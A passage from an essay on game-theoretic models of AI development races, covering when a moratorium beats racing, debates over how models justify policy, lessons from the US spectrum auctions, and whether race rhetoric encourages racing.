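| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 5, the countries have a problem of trust, because each wants to pause if it expects the other to pause. When the cost is 10, self-interest alone is enough for a moratorium. The game changes from one type to the next at costs of about 1.6 and 8.9. Someone who says that racing is inevitable and someone who says that a moratorium is in every country's interest may therefore disagree only about how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a victory is.

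These thresholds depend heavily on other assumptions. If the measure of uncertainty about the technology is 0.2 instead of 0.1, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, and a catastrophe with a cost of 5 then justifies a pause whatever the rival does.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters by experts, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and an American executive order from the same year. This evidence suggests that governments' estimates of the cost are rising, but it can't show whether any estimate has passed 1.6. The trend can also reverse, as when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists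 agree that it can be built safely.

The policy also differs from pausing in the model, which means developing the technology with complete safety, so a country that pauses can still win. The 0.50 in the table is an even chance of a safe victory. Under a lasting moratorium, nobody would win, and the payoff would be the value of a world without superintelligence. The model needs a figure for that value before it can show whether countries would keep to such a moratorium.

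Northcott and Alexandrova, in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, object to the label "Prisoner's Dilemma" even when the payoffs are in the right order. They accept that the game could in principle explain behaviour by identifying its causes. If the situation's structure caused two sides to compete, changing the incentives or the information should change what they do. But someone has to check this in each case. Two petrol stations in a price war resemble the two prisoners in some ways and differ in others, and an explanation has to show why the differences don't matter.

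Northcott and Alexandrova find that researchers rarely do this work. They count almost 16,000 articles on the prisoner's dilemma since 1960, most of which add variations to the theory. Their test case is arguably the best attempt to apply it, Robert Axelrod's account of informal truces in the trenches of the First World War. Soldiers on both sides often held their fire despite pressure from their commanders, and Axelrod explained this as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They conclude that the success of this explanation is greatly overstated.

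Their criticism concerns explanation, so it doesn't rule out using the game to think of possible policies. But it applies to the claim that American and Chinese laboratories race *because* they are in a prisoner's dilemma. To support that claim, a researcher would need evidence that the laboratories see the payoffs this way and would slow down if those payoffs changed. The researcher would also have to show that repeated contact and disagreements inside each company make little difference.

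### A credible world or an open formula

Economists and philosophers disagree about what justifies the step from a model to a claim about the world. Sugden (2000) argues in *Credible Worlds* that a model is an imaginary world, and that we learn from it much as we learn about one city by studying others. One of his main examples is George Akerlof's model of used cars, in which sellers know how good each car is and buyers know only the average. At any price $p$, owners offer only cars that are worth less than $p$ to them, so the average car on sale is worth $p/2$ to its owner. A car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so buyers will pay at most $0.75p$. Because this is always less than the price, no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

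No real market behaves like this, but many economists concluded from the model that hidden information can drive good products out of real markets. Sugden thinks such an inference can be reasonable, and that our confidence in it should depend on how credible the model is as a description of something that could have been true. In a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, he explains that the assumptions must fit together and must also fit what we know about causes in the real world.

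On this view, a race model can support a modest policy conclusion directly. We can easily imagine two laboratories cutting corners because they fear losing, and Hill and Stein found similar pressure among protein researchers, so we may infer that competition tends to make AI developers less careful. However, two models can both seem credible and disagree. A worse disaster does not deter a country from going first in Tan's model but does in the model of Roussel and colleagues, and the two models are about equally easy to believe.

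Alexandrova demands more. According to her joint paper with Northcott, she treats a model as an open formula, a template for a causal claim with blanks that the model cannot fill. Gan's model, for example, would yield "in races with features ___, a binding limit on research reduces risk more than audits do." Researchers have to fill in the blank from outside the model and then test the completed claim. She argues that economic models contain idealisations that nobody can remove, so the model cannot describe what causes the real outcome.

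The two views lead to different advice when a model can't be tested. Sugden would let a government act on a credible model, with confidence in proportion to its credibility. For Alexandrova, an untested model provides only a hypothesis. That is a strict standard for AI, since nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. A government that has to act anyway could prefer measures that would do little harm if the hypothesis were false, such as requirements to report accidents.

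### What the spectrum auctions added to theory

Alexandrova developed her view partly by studying the US spectrum auctions, which economists often describe as a triumph of game theory. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the communications regulator, began auctioning licences for radio frequencies in 1994.

Relying on theory alone had already failed elsewhere. In 1990 New Zealand sold spectrum licences by sealed bids, with the winner paying the second-highest bid, a rule that works well in simple models. John McMillan's *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994) reports that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, because there was little competition and the government had set no minimum price.

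The American problem was harder because the value of one licence could depend on winning another. A telephone company may value a licence for Los Angeles more if it also wins San Francisco, and no existing theorem covered the sale of many such licences. Economists including Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed auctioning the licences all at once over many rounds, so that bidders could watch prices rise and change their plans. The designers added an activity rule that took away some of a bidder's right to bid later if it sat out the early rounds. Without this rule, everyone might have waited for the others to reveal what they were willing to pay.

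Charles Plott and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology then had people bid for real money under the proposed rules and looked for flaws in the rules and the software. In July 1994, the FCC's first auction raised 617 million dollars for ten nationwide paging licences.

In *Progress in Economics* (2009), Alexandrova and Northcott argue that theory deserves only part of the credit. Models suggested useful features, but it took experiments and practical adjustments to make the rules work together, since the effect of one rule could depend on the others. Details outside the models continued to matter. When the FCC let small firms pay in instalments in a later auction, they bid about 10 billion dollars in total, and several of the largest winners went bankrupt.

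The FCC ran its licence auctions and could exclude anyone who broke its rules, but no authority sets the rules for every AI developer in the world. Experimenters could also reproduce the main incentive in the auctions, which was money, whereas no laboratory study can reproduce the danger of a catastrophe. And the FCC could soon see whether an auction had worked, by checking whether the licences sold and the winners paid. If a country adopts a rule on AI research and no catastrophe follows, that doesn't show whether the rule prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

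Some smaller parts of AI policy are more like the auctions. Before a government makes audits compulsory, for instance, researchers could plant known faults in AI systems and see how many the auditors find under different rules. The researchers could vary how long the auditors have, who pays them and whether they can question the company's staff. The test would provide evidence on something Gan's model leaves out, and a failure would do little harm.

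### Does talk of a race encourage racing?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race can be dangerous even if no race exists. Governments that feel threatened may cooperate less and accept lower safety standards. Han and colleagues cite the paper and agree that such rhetoric might strongly influence the outcome, but they leave it out of their model.

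The table for two countries shows when this concern applies. When a catastrophe counts as a loss of 5, a country should pause if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will pause too. Suppose that officials put this chance at 30%, but constant talk of an unstoppable race lowers their estimate to 10%, making racing the better choice. If the rival's officials have heard the same talk, both countries race, as people said they would. When the loss is 1 or 10, the talk doesn't change either country's best choice, because that choice doesn't depend on what it expects the other to do.

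In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the fear had already helped to justify a large expansion of American forces. It is hard to know how much smaller that expansion would have been without the warnings, since the two countries had many other reasons to compete.

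Race models can also show ways out of a race. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. A public AI project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms.

The results of acting alone are less encouraging in Gan's model. If one of three laboratories cuts its research to the level that would be best for all of them, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. After a small cut, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each laboratory keeps anyway. If it is worth less, they speed up. A company that plans to set an example would need to know which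 case it is in.

Researchers can reduce the danger that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe by reporting the conditions for a pause as prominently as the conditions for a race. An official who hears only that two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to offer a pause. If the countries actually have a problem of trust, as they do in the middle row of the table, a negotiator only needs to convince each side that the other is more than 20% likely to stop.
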